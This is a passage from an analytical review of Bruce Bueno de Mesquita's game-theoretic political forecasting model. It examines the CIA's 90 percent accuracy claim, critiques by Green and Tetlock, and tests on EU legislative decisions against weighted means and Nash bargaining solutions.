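The bargaining rounds can change the forecast when there are more actors. Scholz and colleagues reprint the inputs for a case that Bueno de Mesquita published in 1994, on how many years European Community members would wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg wanted 4 years, Belgium, Greece and Ireland wanted 7, and Britain, France and Italy wanted 10. The weighted mean of these positions is 7.4 years and the weighted median is 7. After the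 bargaining rounds, the model forecast 8.35 years, which was closer to the 8.83 years the members settled on, although the outcome was known by the time Bueno de Mesquita published the case.

The same case shows why the stopping rule matters. Bueno de Mesquita added that if the members were willing to negotiate slightly longer, the forecast would rise to 9.05 years and stay there. The actual figure lies between his two forecasts and is close to both, but a reader who wants to score the model needs to know which one to treat as its prediction.

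According to *Predicting Politics*, bargaining ends when the expected losses from another round exceed the expected gains. In practice, the program stops when the predicted median moves only slightly from one round to the next, given how much the players discount the future. If a majority decides, the forecast is the median position in the last round. If one actor holds a veto, the forecast is that actor's position. If the actors remain far apart, the model may predict that they will not agree. The analyst has to decide which of these rules fits the dispute.

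A round has no fixed length, and Bremer had the same problem with his simulated countries. Özdamar calls working out dates from the results more an art than a science. Bueno de Mesquita replies that he has handled timing successfully by asking the experts how much time passes between rounds.

### What a fair test has to separate

All of the model's information about a dispute comes from the experts. Any accuracy figure for it, including the well-known 90 percent, therefore measures the experts and the equations together. To find out what the equations add, a reviewer has to compare the model's forecast with the one the same experts would have made unaided, and with the weighted mean and median of the numbers they supplied. *Computer game theory models* quotes a journalist's account that merely sorting the players by how much they want an outcome and how much support they have gives a reasonably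 good prediction, which suggests that these benchmarks may be hard to beat.

The experts' numbers may also reflect their own forecasts. Özdamar found that he had to explain the model carefully to his experts before they could score the actors consistently. But an expert who understands the model and privately expects a subsidy cut of 40 percent can hardly avoid thinking of that figure when placing the actor in the middle, and some of the model's success would then come from the expert's forecast. The same journalist reports that Bueno de Mesquita sometimes skips the experts and sets the numbers himself after reading newspapers and journals, in which case a test of the model also measures his judgment.

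Small disagreements over the inputs can matter a great deal. In the car emissions case, the two sides were so evenly matched that raising Britain's salience from 90 to 95 would have moved the weighted median before bargaining from 7 years to 10. Bueno de Mesquita rejects the complaint by Brandt and colleagues that his work ignores the experts' uncertainty. He says that for more than ten years he has rerun the model with randomly varied inputs to see how far the forecast moves. This is a sensible precaution, provided that the client sees the range as well as the single figure.

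Varying the inputs does not test the rules, however. Game theory does not require Q to be 0.5, or an actor left alone to drift toward the median. Scholz and colleagues call one of the constants in the risk formula arbitrary. Bueno de Mesquita wrote in *A decision making model* (1997) that he had sacrificed some theoretical purity for practical results, and in 2011 he acknowledged using "arbitrary heuristic rules" for some key computations, leaving it to others to find out how much they matter. Such rules are legitimate in a forecasting tool, as long as the builder does not tune them to the cases used to test the tool.

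Outsiders could not easily investigate any of this because the complete working code was not public for many years. Bueno de Mesquita's former firm owned it, and he maintained that he had published enough of the mathematics for anyone to build something close. Özdamar used the commercial software for his doctoral research without full information about its source code, and had to rely on its output files. Others later tried to rebuild the model, and *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) used an open-source program similar to the 1997 version.

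The model also changed while its reputation was growing. The formulas of 1980 to 1985 left out the target's salience and produced values that grew with the number of countries involved, a fault that Bueno de Mesquita and a co-author corrected in 1986. A success rate that combines forecasts from before and after that date therefore covers at least two models.

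## The CIA evaluation and the 90 percent figure, 1980s to 2010

The claim that Bueno de Mesquita's model is right 90 percent of the time comes from the CIA. Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as a political analyst at the agency and the National Intelligence Council, reported the figure in "Factions and Policon", written for the CIA's classified journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. The agency later declassified the article, and Yale University Press reprinted it in 1995. Feder wrote about the model again in 2002, in the *Annual Review of Political Science*.

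Feder recalls in a 2007 magazine profile of Bueno de Mesquita, republished by the Hoover Institution, that the CIA tried the model on "scores of issues" and made each forecast before the event. This was a much better test than running the model on the crisis of 1914, whose outcome was already known.

### On target and in the bull's-eye

Feder used a metaphor from archery. A forecast that pointed in the right direction was on target, and one that got the outcome exactly right hit the bull's-eye. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, gives the results from Feder's 1995 article for both the model and the experts who supplied its inputs:

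| | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| On target | about 90% | about 90% |
| Bull's-eye | about 60% | about 30% |

The model did no better than the experts on the measure that became famous. If people who knew the country could get the direction right nine times out of ten without a computer, the direction was probably not very hard to forecast.

The bull's-eye figures are much better evidence for the model. If there were 80 issues, the model got 48 exactly right and the experts got 24, and a gap that wide is very unlikely to be luck. But the size of the gap depends on how close a forecast had to be for the scorer to count it as a bull's-eye.

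The model's advantage also depends on what it was compared with. Bueno de Mesquita says it outperformed the experts who provided the data. Feder, in the profile, compares it with the written analyses of the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, which he found vague even when they were right. An analyst might write that a government will probably make a modest cut in its fuel subsidy, while the model forecasts a cut of 40 percent. If the actual cut is 41 percent, the model's forecast counts as a bull's-eye and the analyst's as merely on target, even if the analyst privately expected 40 percent.

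Vagueness is a fault in intelligence reports, so a tool that makes analysts commit themselves is useful. However, the CIA could have gained that benefit more easily by asking its analysts for numerical forecasts. Scoring those forecasts alongside the model's would also have shown what the equations added.

Feder also noted that when the model and the experts disagreed, the model proved right. They can't have disagreed often about the direction of events, because both scored about 90 percent. If they had disagreed about the direction on 10 of 100 issues and the model had been right every time, it would have scored ten points more than the experts, perhaps 95 percent against 85. Most of the disagreements must therefore have been about the exact outcome.

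*Judging Judgment* quotes Feder at length but does not identify who chose the issues or who decided whether a forecast had come true. The selection of issues and the judging of forecasts could each have raised the score without any dishonesty. Analysts might try a new tool on disputes that suit it, with clear parties and a clear scale, and a scorer who knows the model's forecast may count an ambiguous outcome as a correct forecast.

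Feder was a customer, not a seller, which makes him a more credible source, but he was also a committed user. Bueno de Mesquita said in an interview that Feder had used the model more than a thousand times at the CIA. In his 2002 article, Feder suggested that such methods did not fit the culture of the agency, where people saw an analyst as someone who writes reports.

Feder also claimed that a head of government is vulnerable when the model forecasts a policy far from that leader's position, and that he and his colleagues had foreseen the collapse of several governments this way. To judge the method, a reader would also need to know the number of false alarms, meaning governments it marked as vulnerable that then survived.

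Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. According to Bueno de Mesquita, the CIA has declassified that it asked certain questions, but not the years it asked them. Without the dates, nobody can compare the forecasts with what happened next. In *Computer Simulations in World Politics*, McKelvey reports filing a freedom of information request for the CIA's Policon software, manuals and studies from 1978 to 1990. The CIA acknowledged the request in 2022, but its public page still lists it as awaiting a response.

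### From scores of issues to 1,700 cases

The figure gained academic standing from two American political scientists, James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett. In *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies* (1996), they answered critics who thought that the failure to foresee the end of the Cold War had discredited systematic research on international politics. They presented Bueno de Mesquita's model as part of an emerging basis for accurate political prediction.

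The footnotes in their article show that much of its evidence came from people close to the model, although the article is often cited as an independent check. It cites Feder for the CIA's experience. Most of the other forecasts came from Decision Insights, the firm that Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues had founded in 1981 under the name Policon. The source for one statement is a telephone conversation with the chairman of a consulting organization.

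Ray and Russett were careful about dates, however. An article containing a forecast about the two Koreas' admission to the United Nations appeared after the vote, but they point out that the journal's editor had confirmed accepting it before the vote. They also cite the firm's assessment of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, dated August 19, 1991. The coup began that day and collapsed two days later, so the forecast preceded the outcome, though with very little lead time.

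By 2011 the number of cases had grown. In his paper introducing a new version of the model, Bueno de Mesquita wrote that independent auditors had found the old version about 90 percent accurate across more than 1,700 cases. He cited Feder's two articles, as well as Ray and Russett. The profile that quotes Feder on "scores of issues" also credits Bueno de Mesquita with more than 2,000 accurate predictions.

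These numbers may all be correct if they count different things. "Scores" suggests a hundred or so issues that the CIA forecast and then checked. The larger totals may include every run of the model, or every separate question within a project, whether or not anyone checked the forecast. A 90 percent success rate on a hundred issues is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on another 1,600 that nobody checked in the same way.

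In the same 2011 paper, Bueno de Mesquita admitted that the figure's exact meaning was "not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments did not explain how accuracy was measured. By then the figure had been in circulation for at least 15 years.

### How the press shortened it

Journalists and publicists repeated the 90 percent figure without such doubts. The 2007 profile includes it along with Feder's remark about the bull's-eye, but doesn't mention that the experts had also scored 90 percent. The Long Now Foundation's *Predictions & Prescriptions*, a blog post about the profile, omits both the remark and the experts' score, and reports that a CIA analysis "found it to be accurate 90 percent of the time".

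Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneer's Game* (2009) records a public talk from October 2009 at which the host told the audience that Bueno de Mesquita claimed a 90 percent accuracy rate in predicting political trends. She listed several successes, including the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Persian Gulf War, and no failures. The promotional text on Amazon for his book of the same name, reproduced in the blog post *Bruce Bueno de Mesquita* (2009), went further and said that his forecasts in general "have an amazing 90 percent accuracy rate".

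So one customer's finding about the direction of a limited set of events was now being applied to everything the model forecast. The shortened claim was also useful commercially. According to the 2007 profile, Bueno de Mesquita's consulting firm charged at least $50,000 for a project covering two issues.

### Green's objection

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, pointed out in 2002 that the CIA's analysts had also been right 90 percent of the time, and concluded that the model and the experts did equally well. Bueno de Mesquita replied in 2010 and 2011 that Green had ignored the bull's-eye figures in Feder's article, which Green was citing. The 90 percent figure shows no advantage for the model, as Green said, but a fair summary of the article has to include the bull's-eye measure, on which the model did better.

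Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, also tested how well game theorists forecast real conflicts. Green gave 21 of them written descriptions of six disputes, including a nurses' strike and an argument over football players' pay, and asked them to predict the decision that ended each one. Other participants, mostly students, either predicted the decisions without any special method or acted out the disputes in assigned roles.

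| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 27% |
| Unaided judgment | 28% |
| Game theorists | 37% |
| Role-playing | 64% |

The game theorists beat unaided judgment only because of one case, a drug company's decision about one of its products, on which 84 percent of their forecasts were correct. Without that case, their average falls to about 28 percent, the same as guessing. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the test to eight conflicts, and the small advantage disappeared. Game theorists were right 31 percent of the time and students 32 percent. Role-playing was again far more accurate, at 62 percent.

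These experiments do not contradict Feder, because the game theorists did not have Bueno de Mesquita's software or a panel of country experts. They worked from short descriptions and chose their own approach, and some thought game theory did not apply to such problems. Green's results do show that a forecaster's expertise in game theory is no reason to trust the forecast. They also suggest that it would have been well worth testing the model against role-playing on the same disputes.

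### Tetlock's review

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who had found that political experts misremember their own forecasts, reviewed Bueno de Mesquita's *The Predictioneer's Game* and two other books in *Reading tarot on K Street* (Tetlock, 2009). He began with his own research, in which many forecasters had failed to beat a rule that predicts more of the same. He warned that if enough pundits make enough predictions, a few will look brilliant by chance.

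Tetlock was fairly generous to Bueno de Mesquita, whom he called "rare among social scientists in keeping score". *The Market for Predictions* (Farrell, 2009) quotes a passage in which Tetlock also singles him out for attaching probabilities to his forecasts. Tetlock thought most forecasters avoid doing so because vague language protects them from being proved wrong.

His main objection was that a success rate means nothing without a base rate and a count of false alarms. His example was a weather forecaster in Phoenix, who can be right 90 percent of the time by always predicting no rain.

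That objection applies most directly to questions with two possible answers. Bueno de Mesquita replied with 18 questions from the work of Feder and of Ray and Russett to show that the model had been used on hard problems. Only four of them have two possible answers, such as whether the Soviet coup would succeed. Most are about what policy a government will adopt or how far it will go, such as how fully France would take part in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program. For those, the closest equivalent to "no rain in Phoenix" is a forecast that the government will keep its present policy.

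The list gives neither the forecasts nor the outcomes, so it is weak evidence of how hard the questions were, though they sound difficult. An important question, such as what stand the Mexican government would take on official corruption, can have a fairly predictable answer. The experts' own 90 percent figure is a better guide to the difficulty, and it suggests that at least the direction was often foreseeable.

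Tetlock also objected that individual experts are easy to beat. An average of several experts' opinions is usually more accurate than a single expert, so the model might add no more than an average would. Bueno de Mesquita called this "the telling challenge". He replied that governments rely on experts, so beating them has practical value. He also cited tests on European Union decisions that compared his models with averages of the parties' positions.

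He also accused Tetlock of ignoring hundreds of forecasts in peer-reviewed publications, many of them accepted by journals before the outcome was known. This complaint is fair, since anyone can check a dated publication. But he gave no tally of hits and misses, and instead invited readers to go through the forecasts themselves. He listed 13 works as examples. He had written, co-written or co-edited nine of them, and Jacek Kugler, a co-founder of his firm, was an author of two more. One of the 13 was a conference paper.

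A smaller exchange in the same dispute shows how easily a theory can explain a known result. Tetlock described a *Financial Times* contest in which readers had to guess two-thirds of the average guess, between 0 and 100. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, the answer is 0. The actual answer was about 18. Bueno de Mesquita responded that readers wanted to win the prize and had no reason to give the textbook answer, and he showed that players who averaged over four or five steps of reasoning would guess about 18.7. That may be how they thought, but he chose that number of steps after he knew the answer, and two steps would have given about 28.

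### Regime forecasts for 1981 to 2008

*Judging Judgment* also reports a large new test. Bueno de Mesquita gave his new model only data from 1980 and used it to forecast how democratic or autocratic about 100 countries would be in each year from 1981 to 2008.

The scores came from Polity, a research project that rates governments every year, and he converted them to a scale from 0 (most autocratic) to 100 (most democratic). A country's score in 1980 was its starting position, and the size of its economy was its clout. Salience depended on the leader's estimated risk of losing power. The new model also needs a fourth input, flexibility, which measures how willing a player is to compromise. Each bargaining round represented one year.

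The simple benchmark was "no change", meaning that every country keeps its 1980 score. This table gives the size of the errors in points:

| Years | Model, median error | "No change", median error | Model, mean error | "No change", mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 9 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 29 |

In the 1980s the model's average error was twice that of a forecast of "no change". In the 1990s "no change" was still closer for the typical country, but its large errors on countries that had changed completely raised its average error above the model's. After 2000 the model had the smaller error both for the typical country and on average.

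Bueno de Mesquita's explanation for the 1980s is that the model's forecasts were early and events did not match them until around 1990. Such forecasts might be good enough for a planner with a very long horizon, but a government that relied on them in 1983 would have expected changes that did not come for years, and it could not have known whether the forecasts were early or simply wrong.

He stresses that neither the model nor the benchmark used any information from after 1980. This is true of the input data but not of the model, which he introduced in 2009. Its formula for flexibility came from a theory that he and a co-author published the same year. He had also used the 1980 data in a 2002 book to forecast changes in democracy with his older model, so he had a chance to see how that attempt turned out. He also knew, as nobody did in 1980, that communism would collapse in Eastern Europe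 and that many military governments would give way to elected ones.

The exercise is therefore a hindcast, with the same weakness as the task force's test of how an analyst would have done from 1994. Nothing suggests that Bueno de Mesquita adjusted the model to fit the outcome. But an author who knows the outcome is likely to find some assumptions more plausible than others, and a reader can't tell how much that helped.

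"No change" is also a weak benchmark over 28 years in which democracy spread widely. In the data that Bueno de Mesquita published, countries scoring 85 or more in 1980 held nearly two-thirds of the total weight, if weight is clout times salience as in the older model, so one would expect a bargaining model to pull other countries toward democracy. He did not test a rule that moved every country slightly toward democracy each year, which might have done about as well as his model.

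He also tested whether the model could predict if each country's score would change at all by 2008, and it was right for 90 of 98 countries. It predicted change in 76, of which 70 changed, and no change in 22, of which 20 stayed the same. He contrasted this 8 percent error rate with the 36 percent of an earlier statistical study. But the two rates are hard to compare, because that study forecast changes over five-year periods, in which most governments stay as they are, while nearly three-quarters of his countries changed at some point in 28 years.

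His data also suggest a simpler explanation. Exactly 22 countries had a perfect democracy score in 1980, and he set the flexibility of all 22 to zero because his theory holds that such governments do not change. If these are the 22 countries that the model expected to stay the same, the rule that full democracies stay the same and all other countries change would have produced the same 90 right answers without a bargaining model.

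### Predictions published in advance

Bueno de Mesquita also published specific predictions before the event. The most famous appeared in a 1984 article on who would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini. According to the 2007 profile, the model predicted that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would rule together, and Iran specialists at a political science conference ridiculed the idea. After Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president.

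This forecast was a real success, made five years ahead and against the advice of specialists, although the profile makes it sound even less likely than it was. By 1984 Rafsanjani was speaker of parliament and Khamenei was president, yet the profile calls Rafsanjani an obscure junior cleric. It also implies that the clerics defied Khomeini's choice of successor, but Khomeini had dismissed that successor, Hussein-Ali Montazeri, a few months before his own death.

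Hong Kong is a weaker case. Bueno de Mesquita and two co-authors published a book on its future in 1985. In *The New Nostradamus*, an online discussion of the profile, one participant objected to praise for a forecast made 12 years before Britain handed the territory to China. Britain and China had already negotiated the handover by then, so predicting it took no skill. A useful forecast would have covered what the agreement left uncertain, such as how far China would keep its promise of autonomy.

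The profile also describes work for the Pentagon before the November 2004 US election. Bueno de Mesquita says he forecast that al-Qaeda would not attack the United States and that its second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, would resurface around Thanksgiving. Both forecasts came true. But there had been no major al-Qaeda attack there since 2001, so "no attack" was the natural guess, and Zawahiri had appeared in a video as recently as September. The profile came out three years after the events.

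In 2009 he forecast in a public talk how Iran's nuclear program would develop. Participants in the same online discussion complained that his graphs showed the rising and falling power of groups such as "moneyed interests" without defining them, so nobody could check those parts. One participant understood the checkable part to be that Iran would take a middle course between giving up nuclear technology and openly seeking weapons, along with a claim about weapons-grade uranium. Iran did not build a bomb over the next two years, but a forecast of no change would have been right about that too. If he meant that Iran would produce weapons-grade uranium in that time, he was wrong, because Iran began enriching uranium to about 20 percent in 2010 and weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to about 90 percent.

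*The Predictioneer's Game* contained several forecasts that readers could date precisely, because Bueno de Mesquita finished the manuscript in the summer of 2008 and the edited text was ready for the printer about a year later. One forecast was that the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 would fail. The summit ended without a binding treaty, and he notes that most commentators were more hopeful when he wrote the book.

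Other forecasts in the book covered Pakistan's pursuit of the Taliban and al-Qaeda during 2010 and 2011, and depended on how many troops the Obama administration committed. In *Judging Judgment* he calls them "quite accurate". But he had reviewed them in an epilogue written in February 2010, with nearly two years of the forecast period left. American forces found and killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, 15 months after the epilogue was written.

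Successes from different models also tend to be counted in the same record. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) cites a prediction about Egypt, where protesters had overthrown President Hosni Mubarak that February. He explains that the prediction came from selectorate theory, his account of how leaders stay in power by rewarding the supporters they depend on, and did not use expert judgment. The prediction may well have been good, but it is not evidence for the bargaining model that the CIA tested.

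## Bargaining models against simple averages, 1994 onward

Tetlock suspected that Bueno de Mesquita's model might do no better than an average of opinions. Testing this requires many disputes, the experts' numerical estimates for each one and a record of the outcomes, all open to people with rival models. The CIA's cases were too secret, but European Union lawmaking met these requirements, and the main comparisons since 1994 have used it.

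### A shared set of disputes

Most EU decisions are routine, such as how to word health warnings on tobacco. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes a proposal, and ministers from the member states bargain over it in the Council. On some subjects the European Parliament must also agree. Officials who take part can usually tell an interviewer what each government wanted, and the result is public.

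The data set behind most of the comparisons covers 66 Commission proposals from around 1999 and 2000, which researchers divided into 162 disputed issues. The team interviewed more than 150 experts, for 100 minutes on average (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, 2010). For each issue, an expert placed the two most extreme positions at 0 and 100 and the others in between, and also scored the issue's salience, or how much it mattered, to each actor. Most modelers measured each actor's power with a voting-power index, which is based on how often an actor's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

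Before shared data existed, anyone whose favorite model failed could blame the choice of cases, as Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén point out in *Evidence with insight* (2006), but modelers who use shared data can no longer do so.

The data have weaknesses, however. They cover only proposals that led to a decision, so they cannot be used to test whether a model predicts breakdowns. The interviewers aimed to question experts before the final decision, so that the outcome would not color their answers, but this was not a strict rule. Accounts also differ on which positions the experts described. Schneider, Finke and Bailer write that these were the positions held shortly before the Council settled its common position. Arregui Moreno (2006) writes in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Mechanisms in the EU Decision Making Process* that they were the positions held just after the Commission made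 its proposal. Late positions would make forecasting easier, because governments would already have made some concessions.

### The 1994 lead and the 2006 reversal

Bueno de Mesquita and the Dutch sociologist Frans Stokman published the first large comparison in 1994, before this data set existed. They tested several models on 16 issues from five sets of legislation. The expected-utility model did slightly better than the others, but the differences between the best models were not statistically significant. The political scientist Robert Thomson later reanalyzed the data and judged some of the original statistical tests inappropriate. He too found that the expected-utility model's errors were on average slightly smaller than those of a weighted mean of the starting positions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

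Sixteen issues is a small sample, and it amounts to fewer than 16 independent tests because issues from the same piece of legislation often divide the same governments in similar ways.

In 2006 Thomson, Stokman and their colleagues published *The European Union Decides*, which used the data set of 162 issues. Its authors call the expected-utility model the "challenge model" and the weighted mean the "compromise model". Stokman's exchange model was a third contender. In that model, pairs of governments trade concessions, each giving way on the issue it cares less about. Arregui Moreno reports these average errors, in points on the 100-point scale:

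| Model | Clout from voting power | Clout from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 23.5 | 26.2 |
| Exchange model | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Expected-utility model | 28.8 | 31.2 |

When clout was derived from voting power, the expected-utility model did significantly worse than the weighted mean (p = 0.008). According to Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, the model was only a little better than models based only on the EU's formal voting rules, and the weighted mean was the best predictor. They attributed the expected-utility model's lead in 1994 to "statistical good fortune".

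One of the 66 proposals shows how simulated bargaining can make a forecast worse. Arregui Moreno describes a dispute over subsidies for new fishing boats. To qualify, a fleet had to scrap 100 tonnes of old boats for every 100 tonnes of new ones. The Commission wanted to raise the scrapping requirement to 130 tonnes, and Britain wanted between 150 and 180, but most governments wanted no change. On the scale, no change was 0 and Britain's demand was 100.

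The weighted median of the starting positions was 0, and so was the outcome. The expected-utility model assumes that actors near the median are cautious and distant ones take risks. So in the simulation, the Commission, Britain, Denmark and Austria got the majority to give way within a few rounds, and the model forecast 64. The weighted mean was 36, which was also far from the outcome but much closer than the model's forecast.

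### Why an average predicts well

The political scientist Christopher Achen compared the models' accuracy in *Evaluating political decision-making models*, a chapter of the 2006 book. He found that a weighted mean was at least as accurate as every complex model, which was awkward for the modelers because anyone can calculate a weighted mean on paper. Achen also showed that the weighted mean has some theoretical justification.

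The argument starts from the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the deal that maximizes the product of the actors' gains, where each gain is measured against what happens if talks fail. Suppose that an actor's loss from a deal at x is the square of the distance from its own position, xᵢ, and that failure costs everyone K, which is much larger than the loss from any deal. If each actor also has a weight, wᵢ, equal to its clout times its salience, the solution is the x that maximizes:

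Π [K − (x − xᵢ)²]^wᵢ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. When K is large, maximizing that sum is nearly the same as minimizing Σ wᵢ(x − xᵢ)², and the weighted mean is the x that minimizes it. An average should therefore predict well when everyone badly wants an agreement.

This fits the EU, where, according to Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, governments try to reach unanimous decisions even when a majority could legally outvote the rest. Alliances also shift from issue to issue, so a government that makes a concession today can expect help on something else later.

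Caution might also help explain the average's success, but it cannot be the main reason. On a yes-or-no issue, a forecast of 50 is always wrong, but never by more than 50 points. Yet on two-option issues, the weighted mean's average error was just 1.5 points lower than the expected-utility model's, while on issues with a ranked or numerical range of options it was six to seven points lower.

### The revised model

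Bueno de Mesquita introduced a new model in 2009 and published a fuller test of it in 2011. The model keeps clout, salience and position as inputs and adds the fourth input from his regime forecasts, which he calls either flexibility or resolve. Despite the second name, a higher score means more willingness to settle, from 0 for an actor who refuses any compromise to 100 for one who would accept any outcome to get a deal.

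The actors also have to guess what kind of opponent they face. A hawk would rather try to force a rival to give in, even at some loss to itself, than compromise, while a dove would rather compromise. A retaliatory actor fights back when a rival tries to coerce it, and a pacific one gives in. Each actor starts by putting the chance of each trait at 50 percent, then updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For example, if hawks would make a certain threat 80 percent of the time and doves 20 percent, an actor that receives the threat raises its estimate that the rival is a hawk from 50 to 80 percent.

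In each round, every actor plays a short game with every other actor, once as the first mover and once as the second. With 17 actors (the 15 member states at the time, the Commission and the Parliament), that makes 272 games. The first mover can make a proposal, which the other can accept or counter. After a counterproposal, the first mover can offer a compromise or try to coerce the other, which ends in either surrender or a clash that harms both.

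A proposal is credible if the target would give in to coercion, or if the proposed move is smaller than the target's resolve score. An actor with a score of 30 ignores demands to move 40 points unless the other side can force it to. Each actor's new position is the weighted mean of the credible proposals it receives. The forecast is the weighted mean of all credible proposals in a round, smoothed with the rounds just before and after.

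The old model took its forecast from a median, so the new model is closer to the benchmark that beat the old one. When all actors were given equal influence, the new model's forecast was identical to the weighted mean of their starting positions on 63 of the 162 EU issues.

Theory does not determine the whole model, so Bueno de Mesquita chose his own rules for estimating the costs of conflict, for changing clout, salience and resolve between rounds, and for ending the game. In the published version, bargaining stops when the actors' combined payoffs, or their combined utility, would fall in the next round. He left most of the other rules out of the article, saying that other people's choices would probably work as well. He also reports that forecasts became less accurate when he removed the actors' uncertainty about one another. It was reasonable to check this, but if he used the EU cases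 to do it, they had influenced the model before he tested it on them.

### The 2011 test

Thomson supplied nine additional EU issues for which experts had scored resolve. These are the only issues in the test with all four inputs:

| Forecast | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Weighted mean | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| Old model | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Weighted median | 20.0 | 29.4 |

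The new model was clearly the most accurate, and the old one did worse than the weighted mean. But the comparison covers only nine issues. The new model's errors total about 80 points and the weighted mean's about 106, so one more large error could have erased the lead. Bueno de Mesquita also does not report whether the experts scored resolve before they knew the outcomes. An expert who has watched a government give way is likely to remember it as flexible.

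Nobody had scored resolve for the 162 older issues, so he set it to 50 for every actor. To see how much this would reduce accuracy, he did the same for the nine issues. The median error rose to 10.1 with one measure of clout and to 16.0 with another. The mean error rose to about 22, nearly twice that of the weighted mean. He does not explain why the two medians differ, which is puzzling because the choice of clout measure had not affected any of the errors when he used the real resolve scores.

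One of the two measures gives every actor equal clout. The other, "mixed" clout, does this only for decisions that require unanimity and uses voting power for the rest. The next table shows the results for the older issues, with the median error first and the mean error second:

| Issues | Clout | New model | Weighted mean | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 with no existing EU policy | Equal | 8.2 / 16.9 | 8.6 / 19.4 | 10.0 / 29.4 |
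| | Mixed | 8.2 / 19.7 | 8.5 / 19.7 | 10.0 / 28.2 |
| 111 on new laws | Equal | 12.9 / 23.4 | 14.5 / 23.8 | 20.0 / 31.1 |
| | Mixed | 18.9 / 28.0 | 16.6 / 24.7 | 24.4 / 31.3 |
| All 162 | Equal | 12.7 / 22.8 | 14.4 / 22.5 | 20.5 / 30.2 |
| | Mixed | 16.2 / 25.8 | 14.0 / 23.7 | 20.5 / 30.0 |

The new model has a lower error than the old one in every row. The comparison with the weighted mean is much closer. With equal clout, the new model usually has the smaller error, but with mixed clout, the weighted mean has the smaller error on both measures for the 111 issues and for all 162. Sixteen comparisons between the two methods use no real resolve scores, including those for the nine issues with resolve set to 50. The new model has the lower error in seven, the weighted mean has the lower error in eight, and one is a tie. On the 37 issues, the weighted median had the lowest median error, at 5.0.

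The evidence that the new model beats an average therefore comes mainly from the nine issues. If resolve improves forecasts that much, experts could confirm it by scoring resolve for a few dozen new disputes.

### Was the EU an unfair test?

Bueno de Mesquita mainly defends his models by arguing that they describe competitive bargaining, in which actors can threaten one another, whereas EU governments cooperate and meet repeatedly. In *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, a 2004 comment on the EU comparisons, he had already asked whether each model suited disputes that recur among the same parties. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén largely accept the point, writing that threats are probably uncommon in everyday EU decisions and that this may explain the older model's poor results.

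This is why he looked separately at the 37 and the 111 issues. He expected harder bargaining where the EU had no existing policy or was writing a new law instead of amending an old one. The new model has its largest advantage in mean error on the 37 issues, which fits his argument. He also used stepwise regression, a statistical procedure for selecting the forecasts that best explain the outcomes. It selected the new model for the more competitive subsets and the weighted mean for all 162 issues.

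The old model's results fit the argument less well. If cooperation caused its errors, it should have been about as accurate as the weighted mean on the 37 more competitive issues. Its median error was closer to the weighted mean's on those issues, but its mean error was ten points higher, compared with about eight points higher on all 162 issues. Arregui Moreno had also expected the model to do better on issues where the governments were far apart, but found that its errors grew.

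The defense also weakens some of the evidence in the model's favor. The 1994 comparison used European decisions too, so if the EU is the wrong place to test the model, a buyer can learn little from its narrow lead there. Bueno de Mesquita justifies equal clout by citing the EU's cooperative spirit, in which members respect each other as equals. That reasoning is hard to rely on for issues he selected because they were less cooperative.

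Bueno de Mesquita knew the outcomes when he made these choices. He acknowledges that equal clout generally fit the results better, and he used only the equal-clout versions in the regressions, partly because they correlated more closely with the "now-known outcomes". In his reply to Tetlock, he gave one figure per model in each table. He used the mixed-clout result, 10.1, for the nine issues with resolve set to 50, and the equal-clout results for the 37 and the 162 issues. Each time he reported the version in which his model had the smaller errors, and he did not tell readers that the measure had changed.

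Each choice has a plausible reason, and the full 2011 article prints both sets of results, so a reader can discover the problem. But a model with two clout measures and several subsets of issues has many chances to beat a benchmark in at least one combination. He could have avoided this by fixing the subset, the clout measure and the rules in advance and then forecasting decisions the EU had not yet made.

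### A better rival, and a different way to keep score

In 2010, Schneider, Finke and Bailer tested four versions of the Nash bargaining solution on the same 162 issues. The basic version uses only the actors' positions. The others add voting power, salience, or pressure from national parliaments, which might help a government to hold out. They compared all four with the median position.

| Forecast | Mean error | Exactly right | Within 10 points |
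|---|---|---|---|
| Nash with salience | 19.5 | 31 | 73 |
| Basic Nash | 21.0 | 33 | 70 |
| Nash with parliaments | 22.9 | 29 | 63 |
| Nash with voting power | 25.5 | 58 | 74 |
| Median position | 27.2 | 54 | 63 |

The best version had a mean error of 19.5, compared with 22.8 for Bueno de Mesquita's new model, and he conceded that the best version might outperform his own model on EU decisions. He also objected, fairly, that the published results left out median errors, which would show whether a few large misses had decided the ranking.

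Counting exact hits reverses the ranking. The version with voting power was exactly right on 58 issues, nearly twice as many as the version with salience, but its other forecasts were often far off. A Nash solution based on positions alone tends to fall between the actors' positions, so it rarely matches the outcome exactly and rarely misses by much. Feder had counted bull's-eyes in the CIA evaluation, and on the EU data the median would have scored higher by that measure than the model that was most accurate on average.

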